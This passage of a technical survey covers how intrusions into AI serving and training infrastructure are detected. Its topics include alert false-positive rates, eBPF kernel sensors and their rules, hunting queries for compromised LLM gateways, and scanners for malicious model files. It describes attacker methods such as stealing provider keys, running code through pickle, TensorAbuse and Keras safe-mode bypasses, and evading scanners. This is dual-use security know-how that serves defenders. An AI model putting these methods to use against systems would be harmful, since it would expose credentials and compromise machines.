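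Now suppose the rule requires three events in sequence: an installation, a call to the metadata service, and a connection to a destination the container has never contacted before. Assume it detects 90% of malicious installations and gives one false alarm per 100,000 installations. In 100 days it would produce about five false alerts and 0.9 true ones. About 15% of alerts would be real, and analysts would see one alert about every 17 days. But the rule would miss one malicious installation in ten, up from one in a hundred with the simpler rule.

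The result depends on assuming a false alarm rate 1,000 times lower than before. The metadata call may contribute little to that reduction, since so many harmless containers make one, so most of it has to come from requiring a new destination. On a research cluster that constantly downloads from new sites, the two extra conditions might remove only 99% of the false alerts. That would leave fifty, or one every two days, which a team could still investigate. The rule also triggers only on the outbound connection, when the credentials may already be leaving. Unless software blocks the connection automatically, the team would use the alert to cancel the credentials quickly.

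Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection. A later version of the paper's calculation, which Beznosov (2012) reproduces for students in *Intrusion Detection*, assumes a system with a million records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even a detector that caught all 20 records could flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 and still have two-thirds of its alarms be real.

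Real alert queues are worse than that. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre, the team that reviews an organisation's alerts. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation. A rule for package installations would add more alerts of this kind.

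Analysts usually respond by adding an exclusion, an instruction not to alert in a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and U traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The collection is not specific to machine learning, but its history suggests that an exclusion for notebook servers, though sensible when written, would probably still be in force when an intruder started installing packages on them.

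A less drastic option is to keep the noisy rule but stop treating its matches as alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes an operations centre that does this with about 9,000 of its roughly 290,000 network rules. Analysts consult the matches when they search for intruders or when they are already investigating another alert. Records of package installations could be used the same way. They would be useless as alarms but would help analysts explain a strange outbound connection.

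### Dashboards that measure something else

Owners of AI systems often monitor them closely, but for speed and quality. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists the measurements that model-serving program reports: how many requests are running or waiting, how long answers take, how many tokens (pieces of text) go in and out, and how full its memory cache is. It includes nothing about new processes, opened files or outbound connections. Other tools check whether a model's answers are becoming less accurate.

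An intruder who copies a provider key changes none of these readings. A miner might slow the model down, but an operator is more likely to suspect heavy demand. The readings can also be wrong. On one compromised Ray cluster, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. They attribute the difference to a hidden miner. In the same campaign, the attackers limited their CPU use to about 60%, which left enough capacity for legitimate jobs to keep running.

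Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Inference Server Observability in Kubernetes*, argues that performance tools are poorly placed to detect attacks because they record requests and answers but not what the server does in between. The main example is a set of flaws in Nvidia's Triton server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* shows that an outsider could get Triton to reveal the name of a private area of memory, read and alter that memory through Triton's normal interface, and then take over the server.

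Hirschberg, whose company ARMO sells the kind of monitoring the article recommends, says that every performance metric would have looked normal until the attacker had a shell. Wiz did not test this, and it reported a research finding, not an attack on a customer. The first step of the attack also makes Triton return an unusual error message to an oversized request, so an owner who kept and read error logs might have had a clue. But vLLM's own list of metrics supports Hirschberg's basic point, because an owner who relied on those metrics would have no record of a new shell.

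### Machines without a sensor, and containers without a past

A security team can monitor only the machines it knows about. A developer can set up Ollama on a rented machine without telling anyone, and the company's sensors, log collection and alert rules will not cover it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes self-hosted models as an unmanaged layer without the central monitoring that commercial model providers have. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a survey by SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Some were on home networks, so the total does not measure how many companies have servers they have forgotten about.

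Vulnerability scans don't fill this gap, because a scanner typically compares installed software with a list of known flaws, and an up-to-date server with no password has no flaw to match. In data from its cloud security product, Microsoft (2026) found attackers exploiting AI services that were open to the internet with weak or missing authentication. Most scanners also left out the disputed flaw in Ray, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

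Even on a known machine, the evidence may not last. Kubernetes deletes containers, along with the files inside them, when demand falls or a job ends. Logs survive only if they were copied elsewhere. NHIMG, a group that publishes guidance on the identities of programs, warns that short-lived jobs leave sparse logs and often share one identity. A cloud record may then show which role read a storage bucket, but not which of 200 finished jobs was using that role.

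Anomaly detection can also fail on short-lived containers, because a container may be gone before the detector has learned what is normal for it. Hirschberg recommends learning one pattern of normal behavior for all copies of the same service, so that the pattern outlasts any single container. This seems sensible for an inference service whose copies all do the same work, but it would be less useful for research jobs that differ every time.

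### Is the problem only what counts as a signal?

Sharma and Sedai conclude that the gap is in what defenders have "decided counts as signal", not in "detection capability". If so, defenders could close it by changing their rules, without new sensors.

Existing alerts and logs already covered some signs of these attacks. In April 2025, Microsoft's list of alerts for containers included access to the metadata service and privileged containers. On the Ray clusters, anyone who read the job history could have found the attackers' remote shells, one of which stayed open for 22 hours.

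Wiz's *IMDS Abused* shows that metadata calls can help reveal attacks. Wiz's researchers used sensors on customers' systems to learn which programs normally make these calls, then looked for common programs that almost never do. One was Pandoc, a document converter, which requested sensitive metadata in fewer than 2% of the environments where it ran. An attacker had submitted web pages that made Pandoc fetch the metadata service's address while converting them. The same search uncovered an attack through the database ClickHouse. Both attempts failed, the first because the metadata service required a session token and the second because the machine's credentials gave little access.

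This method works because a document converter has no reason to ask for cloud credentials, while Python programs often do. Elastic's ready-made rule *Unusual Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* looks for calls from tools such as Python and the download program curl. In an inference container, however, both the legitimate software and a malicious package are likely to appear as Python. To separate them, a sensor would have to record which package's code made the call, or connect the call to what happened next. Many owners don't collect such detail, so better rules for detecting the 86-second breach itself may require more detailed telemetry.

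In other cases, there was no record to reinterpret. The RAGFlow hook copied keys from inside the application, without starting a process that a sensor could report. Unscanned model files had produced no scan results to ignore. A server outside the inventory may have no sensor at all.

On a managed AI platform, the cloud provider runs the machines and the customer supplies only code and data. As senyuuri notes in *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, the customer's audit log may record that a training job ran but not what the job did. Hirschberg lists four kinds of activity worth monitoring on an inference server: loading models, handling requests, using the graphics processors and making outbound connections. On the managed services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, customers can't observe the first three with their own sensors, and for outbound connections they can see the destination but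 not the program responsible. Customers can't recover the missing events by writing a different detection rule. Either the provider has to supply the records, or the customer has to move the model to machines where it can install a sensor.

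## How does detection on the running machine work?

On a machine where the owner can install a sensor, runtime detection usually starts in the kernel. Notebooks, gateways and intruders' scripts all depend on system calls, which one kernel sensor can record regardless of the language each program is written in.

### From a system call to an alert

Most recent sensors use eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's code. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or access memory it shouldn't. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compare eBPF with four other ways of recording kernel activity and conclude that only eBPF does well on speed, coverage and safety together. For example, a custom kernel module can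 be just as fast, but a mistake in it can crash the machine.

An eBPF program attaches to a point in the kernel and runs whenever a program's activity reaches it. These points include the start and end of system calls, and the security hooks where the kernel checks whether to allow an operation such as opening a file. An eBPF program at a security hook can refuse the operation as well as record it.

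Records from a security hook are also more reliable. When a system call begins, details such as the file name may still be in the calling program's memory, and the program could change them after the sensor has read them. By the time a security hook runs, the kernel has made its own copy of them. Houssel and colleagues found that 30 of the 41 system calls in the attack signatures of Falco, an open-source detection tool, take at least one detail from the caller's memory.

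After the sensor records a system call, it places the record in a ring buffer, according to Falco's *Getting Started*. The buffer is a fixed area of memory that a program outside the kernel reads from. If events arrive faster than that program can read them, the sensor loses some.

The raw record identifies the program, its user and its container mostly by number. Falco adds details from the container software and Kubernetes so an analyst can tell which service was involved. It then compares the event with each rule and produces an alert if one matches. Falco can write the alert to a file, send it to a web address or pass it to another program, which may take action.

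### One rule and three events

The following pseudocode rule flags when an AI gateway starts a shell that reads process secrets. It works because Linux presents each process's environment, including any keys in it, as a file.

```
when a program opens a file for reading:
    if the file contains another process's environment
    and the program is a shell, or has a shell among its ancestors
    and that shell has an AI gateway among its ancestors
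    and the command is not on the list of approved maintenance
    then send an alert with the container, user, command and lineage
```

Suppose the gateway's container has just started, and the gateway launches a shell to fill in a configuration file. Elastic's *Web Server Exploitation Detected via Defend for Containers* lists this kind of start-up work among the harmless reasons for a web server to start a shell. The shell descends from the gateway, but the rule raises no alert because the shell opens a template rather than another process's environment.

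Later, an engineer opens a shell in the same container through Kubernetes and reads the gateway's environment to check a setting. This time the file matches the rule, but the container software started the shell, so the gateway is not among its ancestors and there is again no alert. An intruder with a stolen Kubernetes login would look the same, so the owner needs a separate rule for shells that people open through Kubernetes.

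An intruder who exploits the gateway, as in the LiteLLM case, makes the gateway start the shell. When the shell, or a tool it runs, opens the gateway's environment, all the rule's conditions are met and the alert shows the whole chain from gateway to file. In the LiteLLM intrusion the gateway also started Python without a shell, so a working version of the rule would have to cover interpreters such as Python too.

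Falco can apply this rule because the rule depends only on one event, the opening of the file, and the lineage of the program that opened it. A rule about a sequence of events is harder to apply. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, points out that Falco evaluates each event separately and can't make a rule depend on what the same process did earlier. Galletta's experimental tool, BPFence, stores a small amount of information about each process inside the kernel. In one example policy, a process may read a private SSH key and then connect to another machine's SSH port, but BPFence kills it if it then runs a command, even though each step could be legitimate on its own.

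The tools also differ in whether they can stop an attack. Galletta explains that Falco's rules can only raise alerts, because Falco observes a system call after the kernel has carried it out. BPFence and Tetragon, another open-source eBPF tool, can use a security hook to block the operation.

An alert may still be fast enough to limit the damage. *Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools* (Syairozi and Arizal) measured average detection times of 0.4 to 1.6 seconds for Falco, Tetragon and a third tool, Tracee. In the 86-second breach, an automatic response at that speed could have cut the container's network connection before the credentials left. But a program can read its neighbour's keys in far less than a second, so only a block would prevent the read itself.

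A mistaken blocking rule stops legitimate work, which could mean losing a training job that has run for days. Galletta's policy language prevents one kind of mistake by accepting a blocking rule only if the kernel can still refuse the event. Any other rule, including one that requires something to happen before a deadline, can only trigger an alert.

### Signals and the legitimate activity that resembles them

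Process lineage, which gave the first sign of the LiteLLM intrusion, works best for applications with a narrow job. One of Falco's *Default Rules* raises an alert when a database program starts any other program, and even this rule needs an exception for a backup tool. Web applications vary more. Elastic's *Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server* warns that network-management products may run shell commands through their web server during normal operation. With workflow tools such as Kestra, the command matters more than the lineage. A start-up script runs the same few commands every time, so an unfamiliar command is easier to notice.

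Reading another process's environment is rarer, and Microsoft considers it a strong signal in containers. But engineers also do it when they investigate faults, and some monitoring agents do it to identify the services on a machine. An owner can exempt a known agent by its location and parent process. Exempting it by name alone would be risky, since the LiteLLM intruder gave a malicious program the name of the Python interpreter.

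Connections to the container control socket are harder to judge because some workflow tools use it to run each task in its own container, and build systems and monitoring agents use it too. A kernel sensor normally records that a program connected to the socket but not what it requested, because, as Houssel and colleagues note, security telemetry rarely captures the contents of the data that programs pass. The record of a workflow tool starting a task may look much like the record of an intruder listing the secrets of neighbouring containers. A connection from a shell or download tool is more suspicious than one from the workflow tool's own process. Removing the socket from containers that don't need it is better than monitoring it there.

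Microsoft advises alerting on programs that start from folders anyone can write to, and blocking execution from temporary folders where practical. It often isn't practical on machine learning systems, because installers unpack files into temporary folders and run them there. A program's location is more informative when it conflicts with something else about the program, such as when a program with the Python interpreter's name runs from one of these folders.

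New login keys and scheduled tasks are common signs of persistence, but administrators' tools create both whenever they set up a machine. Falco's maintainers describe their rule for scheduled tasks as "highly generic" and say it needs adjusting before use. Either event is more unusual inside a container, because people seldom log in to containers over SSH, and a task scheduled there would normally disappear when Kubernetes replaced the container.

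A fresh installation of Falco doesn't check for all of this. The Falco project sorts its rules by maturity, and only the stable ones load by default. The project's overview lists 25 stable rules, about 28% of the total. The rules for scheduled tasks, reads of SSH files, unexpected database processes, metadata-service calls, privileged containers and package installations are all in the "incubating" group, which the owner has to add. The rule for outbound connections to unapproved destinations is deprecated and disabled. According to the project, using it requires studying the owner's normal traffic, and it may be noisy.

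Falco's documentation suggests using some of these rules as context, much as the operations centre in *Ruling the Unruly* used its noisy network rules. For example, it says an alert from another rule deserves closer inspection if the rule matched inside a privileged container.

### How Microsoft's queries combine signals

Microsoft published its account of the three compromises with ten hunting queries, which are searches that analysts run over stored telemetry. Nine search records of program starts, and the tenth searches records of network connections.

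The first query has three conditions. The parent process must belong to LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra. The new program must be a shell, a Python interpreter or a download tool. Its command line must contain one of six terms, including the file that holds the main process's environment, the name of the database login setting and a common text encoding. A start-up script that only launches a shell would meet the first two conditions but probably not the third.

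Another Microsoft query looks for commands that contain a word such as "key", "token" or "password" and also mention LiteLLM or one of the two LiteLLM database tables that hold keys. Searching for those words alone would return a great deal of ordinary activity on any server. A third query looks for commands that combine a text-search tool, a file or setting likely to hold secrets, and a secret-related word.

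Microsoft tells analysts to compare the results of different queries over time, and notes that a single match "may represent administrative activity". It has more confidence in matches that combine a gateway parent process, access to secrets and outbound communication. If the matches also include programs in temporary folders and attempts at persistence, it says analysts should investigate them as a possible complete intrusion.

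Combining signals helps less when legitimate activity tends to produce them together. Suppose that, among the harmless programs a gateway starts, one in 100 is a shell, one in 100 reads secrets and one in 100 connects to an outside address. If these traits were unrelated, only one harmless program in a million would have all three. But a nightly backup script might start as a shell, read the database login and send a copy of the database to outside storage, so the combination would appear every night. The owner could exempt that exact script, which would make matches rare again. Microsoft advises tuning the queries for approved gateway maintenance.

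Microsoft describes some of the queries as producing few false positives but gives no counts. It wrote them after studying these intrusions, so finding the same intrusions again would be a weak test. The first query covers three products, but its six terms come mostly from the LiteLLM attack, so it might miss a Kestra workflow that listed neighbouring containers and fetched a miner. None of the ten queries looks for use of the Docker socket, although Microsoft advises defenders elsewhere in the post to include it.

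The queries also depend mainly on the text of commands. A search of command lines won't find a program reading an environment file if the command that started the program doesn't name the file. The pseudocode rule above would detect this because it uses a record of the file being opened. Collecting file-open records from every machine produces far more data than collecting records of program starts, which is a practical reason to search command lines first.

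### Code that runs inside the application

A kernel sensor can record only activity that reaches the kernel. A program can read a key already in its own memory, or change how one of its functions works, without making a system call. Houssel and colleagues acknowledge that an attack confined to a program's memory may be invisible in the kernel, but argue that the attacker's later actions are usually visible there.

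The RAGFlow compromise only partly supports this. Installing the hook and sending out each stolen key both involved system calls. But RAGFlow's own process, which also contacts model providers, made the connections. The kernel's record would not show that different code was responsible, so detection would depend on recognising the destination as unusual.

Monitoring inside the application can supply the missing detail. eBPF can attach to functions in ordinary programs as well as to the kernel, and Houssel and colleagues list Tetragon among the tools that do this. Developers can also add logging to the application or its libraries. For RAGFlow, a useful record would have shown which code ran whenever a user saved a provider key. But someone has to choose which functions to monitor in advance and update the monitoring when the application changes. This is harder with Python because a sensor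 attached to the interpreter may record the interpreter's internal functions instead of the application's.

*Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a system called Serverless AI Shield. It protects models on "serverless" platforms, where a cloud provider runs a customer's function on demand and manages the machine underneath. The customer can't install a kernel sensor there, so the Shield wraps the function in another layer of code. That layer checks incoming requests, monitors the running environment for changes and clears leftover data between calls. Other parts of the system check packages, permissions and model files before deployment, and analyse logs afterwards.

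In their own attacks on these platforms, Pathade and colleagues inserted code into Python's cache of loaded modules, and it stayed active in later calls until the container shut down. The Shield looks for this kind of change, but its designers say it can't detect every advanced method of persistence. As with all monitoring inside an application, an intruder whose code runs in the same process may also be able to alter the Shield itself.

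A file-integrity check, which compares the application's files with a trusted copy, would have been a simpler way to find the RAGFlow hook. It would have found both the hidden file and the altered start-up file. It would not find the change that Pathade and colleagues made, because that change existed only in memory. These checks also don't work well on machines where packages change every day, unless the owner limits them to files that should stay fixed, such as the application's start-up code.

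A check that compares snapshots can miss a file that an intruder changes and restores between two of them. A sensor at a security hook can avoid this gap by recording or refusing each write as it happens. One of Galletta's policies lets only approved programs change protected files. For a container whose code should never change, it is simpler to make the application's folder read-only.

All of these methods run on the machine under attack, and an intruder with administrator rights may switch them off. Some defences against this also run in the kernel. For instance, a published example policy for Tetragon logs all attempts to load a kernel module, and Galletta's version blocks them. A more independent option is a data-processing unit, a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA sells these cards as BlueField, with software that can inspect the main computer's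 memory from the card.

Taking over the main computer doesn't automatically give an intruder control of such a card, so monitoring can continue after the ordinary sensor has stopped. But the card's software has to work out from raw memory which programs are running and what they are doing, and it may miss short-lived activity between inspections. To recognise a hook like the one in RAGFlow, it would also need detailed information about Python's memory layout. The card's main advantage is that it is hard to disable, but it complements monitoring inside the application rather than replacing it. It is also special hardware, which cloud customers usually can't add to the machines they rent.

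### Detection rates and overheads in tests

| Tool and test | Attacks | Caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPFence on a laptop (Galletta) | 7 scripts | All | None in 7 harmless scripts | 5.5% fewer web requests served |
| Falco, Tetragon and Tracee on small Kubernetes clusters (Syairozi and Arizal) | 3 scripts, 20 runs each | All | None | 0.007 to 0.43 of a processor core |
| Serverless AI Shield on three cloud platforms (Pathade and colleagues) | Number not given | 94.2% | 2.3% | 8.7% more response time |
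| Simple eBPF sensors on a 24-core server (Houssel and colleagues) | None | Not tested | Not tested | 0.8% to 9.1% more processor time |

The perfect scores come from only seven attack scripts. Even if Galletta's scripts were a random sample of real attacks, a detector that misses one attack in three would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. They were not a random sample, because Galletta wrote the policies to match the attack patterns. The paper also assumes the attacker isn't actively trying to avoid the policies, although BPFence has some protection against such evasion.

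Syairozi and Arizal ran more trials, but repeating one script 20 times mainly shows that a tool behaves consistently. Their three attacks were escaping from a container, overloading the processor and running the XMRig miner. They don't describe any legitimate workload on the clusters during the tests. A detector has few chances to raise a false alarm on a cluster without notebooks, package installations or training jobs, so their result of zero false alarms can't be assumed to hold on a busy research cluster.

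Overhead figures are easier to apply to other systems, provided the workload is similar. In separate tests, Houssel and colleagues had programs create files, accept network connections or start other programs 50,000 times. The simplest sensors added about 8% to 9% to processor time in the file test and about 1% to 2% in the others. Monitoring should therefore add more overhead to a training job that opens millions of small images than to a server that loads one model and answers requests from memory.

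Restricting a sensor to the container of interest reduces its overhead. In the process test, recording everything and sorting it afterwards added 1.66%, while attaching the sensor to a single container added 0.45%. Complete products do more work than these simple sensors. Galletta cites Her and colleagues (2025), who measured nearly 10% overhead for both Falco and Tetragon in a test that repeatedly started programs, and notes that the vendors report lower figures.

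A low overhead can also mean that the sensor is losing events. Houssel and colleagues tested five research systems that record the history of programs and files. Four of them lost 90% to 100% of the expected events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, and its overhead was 5.9% in the network test and 12% in the file test. The workloads were deliberately heavy, and the four systems that lost events were also building a graph of how events were related. But they found considerable losses in widely used monitoring agents too. An owner can check a sensor for such losses by performing a known number of actions under load and counting how many appear in the records.

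Serverless AI Shield has the only test in the table designed for machine learning. Pathade and colleagues tested it with image classifiers, language models and recommendation systems on the function services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They combined staged attacks in a laboratory, a simulation of production traffic and exercises with professional penetration testers. The increase in response time ranged from 14.3% for models under 50 megabytes to 3.2% for those over 500 megabytes. Starting a function that had been idle took 12.3% longer, and running costs rose by 11.4%.

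The 94.2% detection rate is much harder to interpret. It covers attempts to copy a model through its public interface, misleading inputs and poisoned training data as well as intrusions into infrastructure. Results for individual categories range from 88.5% to 98.2%, and some measure prevention or the accuracy of a scan instead of detection. Because Pathade and colleagues don't report how many attacks they ran, nobody can calculate the margin of error. They also compare their system with three commercial products that they identify only as Vendors A, B and C, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

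Pathade and colleagues also don't say what unit of activity the 2.3% false alarm rate applies to. In one of their case studies, a financial institution uses the Shield to protect a fraud-detection system that handles about 12,000 transactions a minute. If the rate applied to each transaction, the institution would receive about 276 false alarms a minute. If it applied to longer periods of activity, there could be few enough for a team to investigate.

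## Can a malicious model file be caught when it is loaded?

A team can test a downloaded model file before any production server loads it, instead of waiting for a kernel sensor to catch a malicious model in production. How much the team can find depends on the file's format and on whether the team only reads the file or also runs it.

### Why loading a model can run code

The PyTorch framework saves models using pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of them call functions with arguments that the file supplies. A model may need these calls to recreate its layers, but an attacker can use them to run operating system commands while the victim is loading the file. The attack doesn't require a software flaw, because pickle is designed to make these calls.

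Google's framework TensorFlow has a similar weakness. Its SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations, some of which can read files, write files or send data over a network. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, call the abuse of these operations TensorAbuse. They identified 1,083 TensorFlow functions that persist in a saved model and used 20 of them to build four attacks. One stole a file, one revealed the victim's network address, one ran the attacker's code and one gave the attacker remote access. At the time, the scanner ModelScan and the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub detected none of the attacks.

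The TensorAbuse attacks take effect during inference, so a test that only loads the file would miss them. TensorFlow's security policy treats models as programs and states that there are "no good ways" to detect malicious models. It recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine.

### What safer formats remove

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share weights in files that can't run code (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). A safetensors file contains a short description in JSON, a text format for data, followed by the weights, and has no instruction for calling a function. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises developers to choose a safe format at the start or convert their models before sharing them. Converting a pickle file usually means loading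 it once, so this is best done on an isolated machine.

But a working model needs code that defines its structure as well as weights. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that taking this code from an unverified source brings back the original risk. A malformed file might also exploit a bug in the program that reads it. The security policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, recommends running all untrusted models in a sandbox.

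Formats that rebuild a whole model from a description are harder to secure. Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, stores a model's structure as JSON and offers a "safe mode" for loading models. JSON can't run code, but Keras calls Python functions named in the file. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways to run code despite safe mode and three more in Skops, a comparable format for the scikit-learn library.

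In the first Keras flaw, a file could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer. Keras's developers then limited files to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own, but the researchers found that Keras's own functions could turn safe mode off. The third flaw was that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting, without warning, for files in an older format. The developers of Keras and Skops have since fixed all six flaws. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer considers safe mode a security boundary.

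Users may trust such settings too much. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners code that loaded a shared Keras model. With safe mode off, their average comfort was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 of them worried that the file might run code. With safe mode on, average comfort rose to 7.8 and only eight had that worry. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contacts.

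### Reading the file without running it

A static scanner reads a file and looks for functions or structures on a list of dangerous ones. It is fast and can find code that would not run during a test. Its main weakness is the list, because an attacker can use a function that isn't on it, and a listed function may be harmless in a particular model. An attacker can also pack the file in a way the scanner can't open.

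Hugging Face runs several static scanners on uploaded files. With its permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded attacks based on the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth got no label because one scanner never finished. Both "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so the label meant only that no scanner had found anything. Hugging Face also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a Lambda layer, which can hold custom code.

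*PAIT TF 301*, scanner maker Palo Alto Networks' description of threats from TensorFlow's file operations, recommends avoiding SavedModel where possible. This is practical for a team that can choose its format, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular SavedModel is malicious.

### Running the file in isolation

A dynamic scanner loads the file in an isolated environment and records its system calls. The attacker's packaging then matters much less, because the code has to unpack itself to run. However, a framework can make thousands of system calls while loading a harmless model. Ali and Case cite an earlier dynamic study in which 84% of the flagged models were false alarms because the method couldn't distinguish harmless from malicious use of the same call.

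The tool ModelShield wraps the framework's functions for loading and running models and tags each system call with the model operation that caused it. The tags carry over to other threads and to any programs the model starts. After loading the model, ModelShield gives it made-up input, such as a random image, to trigger any code that runs only during inference. It then compares the tagged calls with 195 attack patterns. In a typical pattern for theft, the model reads a credential file, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as much data as it read.

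Ali and Case first tested ModelShield on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. Other researchers had published this collection with PickleBall, a tool that blocks any function a model's library doesn't need. ModelShield raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files, or 56%. The 37 misses had several causes:

- 23 files ran but did nothing that ModelShield considers harmful. Sixteen of these only printed text.
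- Five needed software packages that the test environment lacked. ModelShield caught all five once the researchers had installed the packages.
- Four were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux.
- Four were defective or needed a missing file.
- One contained no attack and had the wrong label.

Ali and Case argue that none of these is a classification error, since ModelShield flagged every malicious pattern it observed. This is a reasonable defence for files that only print a message. It is weaker for the cases of missing packages, because a victim's machine may well have a package that the test environment lacks.

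The second test used 25 pickle-based files that disguised their attacks with unusual functions or packaging, plus the four TensorAbuse attacks. ModelShield caught all 29. The best static scanner, ModelAudit, caught 19 of the 25 disguised files.

ModelShield detected each TensorAbuse attack during inference. In the file theft, it recorded the model reading a private SSH key, connecting to the attacker's server and sending data. The remote-access attack added a login key and made an outside connection, and the code-execution attack wrote a script to a temporary folder. In the attack that revealed the network address, the model read processor details and then contacted the server. ModelScan flagged two of the four attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but Ali and Case gave them no credit because both scanners raised the same alerts on harmless models with the same operations. Such alerts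 could still be useful to a team whose own models never use those operations.

The third test was ModelShield's scan of 145,000 public models, which found 41 malicious ones. ModelAudit caught 38 of the 41 and ModelScan caught 12. This comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only malicious files that ModelShield had caught. As a check, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, of which eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

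Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Most of the rest seem to have been demonstrations of how to get past scanners, judging by names that include "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). Real malware was therefore closer to one model in 72,500 than one in 3,500. One of the two real cases posed as a version of the Qwen2 language model and opened a remote shell. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. A size check would have exposed it, because the file was 10 kilobytes and a genuine model of that kind would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights.

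### What is normal at each stage

ModelShield looks for known kinds of harm. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead presents MOAT, a design that lists what a model should do and treats everything else as suspicious, and a working version called RE-MOAT. The approach suits models because those in the same framework use much the same code, so their interactions with the rest of the machine are predictable. It would cause too many false alarms for software in general, because legitimate programs differ so much.

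The lists depend on whether the model is being loaded, used for inference or saved. Loading requires reading the model file, and PyTorch may also write temporary files while it unpacks the model. Inference is mostly arithmetic, which needs no system calls, so a model has much less reason to write a file. A training program has to write to storage when it saves a new version of a model. A write that is normal during saving could therefore be suspicious during inference. Neither of the 2026 studies tested saving.

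RE-MOAT starts the framework and its libraries before recording, so that it doesn't attribute their start-up activity to the model. To build the lists of allowed actions, Digregorio and colleagues ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst checked each new action to make sure an attacker couldn't abuse it. The lists have four to 21 entries, and those for loading PyTorch and Keras models allow no network connections.

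In the network-address attack, ModelShield recorded the model reading processor details, which the list for TensorFlow inference allows. The connection to the attacker's server was therefore better evidence of the attack.

The loading and inference lists for Keras are almost the same. Both let the model run a small program that identifies the operating system, for example, but only the loading list lets it read information about the machine's memory. Excluding start-up activity may therefore matter more for Keras than separating the two stages. The researchers did not compare separate lists with a single combined one.

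Digregorio and colleagues ran RE-MOAT on 31 test attacks, and it caught all of them without rules for any specific flaw. The attacks included the four TensorAbuse attacks and four that used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. Many of the 31 are similar, because they pursue the same four goals through ten weaknesses.

RE-MOAT then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which manual inspection confirmed were malicious. Since there were no false alarms, the false alarm rate for similar files is probably below one in 25,000. The test is much weaker evidence about missed attacks, because it covered only loading, the researchers did not inspect the files that RE-MOAT passed, and they had already excluded 12% of the 88,789 files they started with because these needed packages that were not installed.

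### The same files, scored twice

Both teams also compared their tools with others on the PickleBall collection. The table uses the collection's original labels, except that Digregorio and colleagues corrected the mislabelled file and left out three Windows attacks.

| Tool | ModelShield study: caught, of 84 | ModelShield study: false alarms, of 252 | RE-MOAT study: caught, of 80 | RE-MOAT study: false alarms, of 254 |
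|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (static) | 75 | 16 | 73 | 16 |
| PickleScan (static) | 79 | 16 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelAudit (static) | 82 | 91 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fickling (static, or checks during loading) | 2 | 252 | 80 | 96 |
| PickleBall (restricted loading) | 84 | 51 | 80 | 52 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode (restricted loading) | Not tested | Not tested | 80 | 96 |
| DynaHug (dynamic) | 84 | 252 | Not tested | Not tested |
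| ModelTracer (dynamic) | Not tested | Not tested | 42 | 1 |
| ModelShield (dynamic) | 47 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| RE-MOAT (dynamic) | Not tested | Not tested | 59 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's detection rate depends on which files count as malicious. It missed 21 of the 80 files labelled malicious, or 26%, but Digregorio and colleagues argue that those 21 could not harm a machine. Eighteen did little more than print a message, and the other three were broken, incomplete or never ran their code. With the 21 files relabelled as harmless, RE-MOAT caught all 59 remaining attacks and still raised no false alarms.

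The two dynamic tools also give different results for some files. ModelShield ignored four model files that wrote text files with names like "YOUAREHACKED". RE-MOAT's described misses include no model files of this kind, which makes sense because a model has no reason to write such text files. Checking against a list of permitted actions can catch an attacker's harmless trial run, which a list of known attacks would miss because nothing in the run is recognisably harmful.

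Fickling's two results differ so much because the teams used it differently. Ali and Case used it to read the files, and it could not parse PyTorch's archives. Digregorio and colleagues used a mode that checks a pickle's instructions during loading. Weights-only mode raises many false alarms because it refuses complete models by design.

### The cost of testing every file

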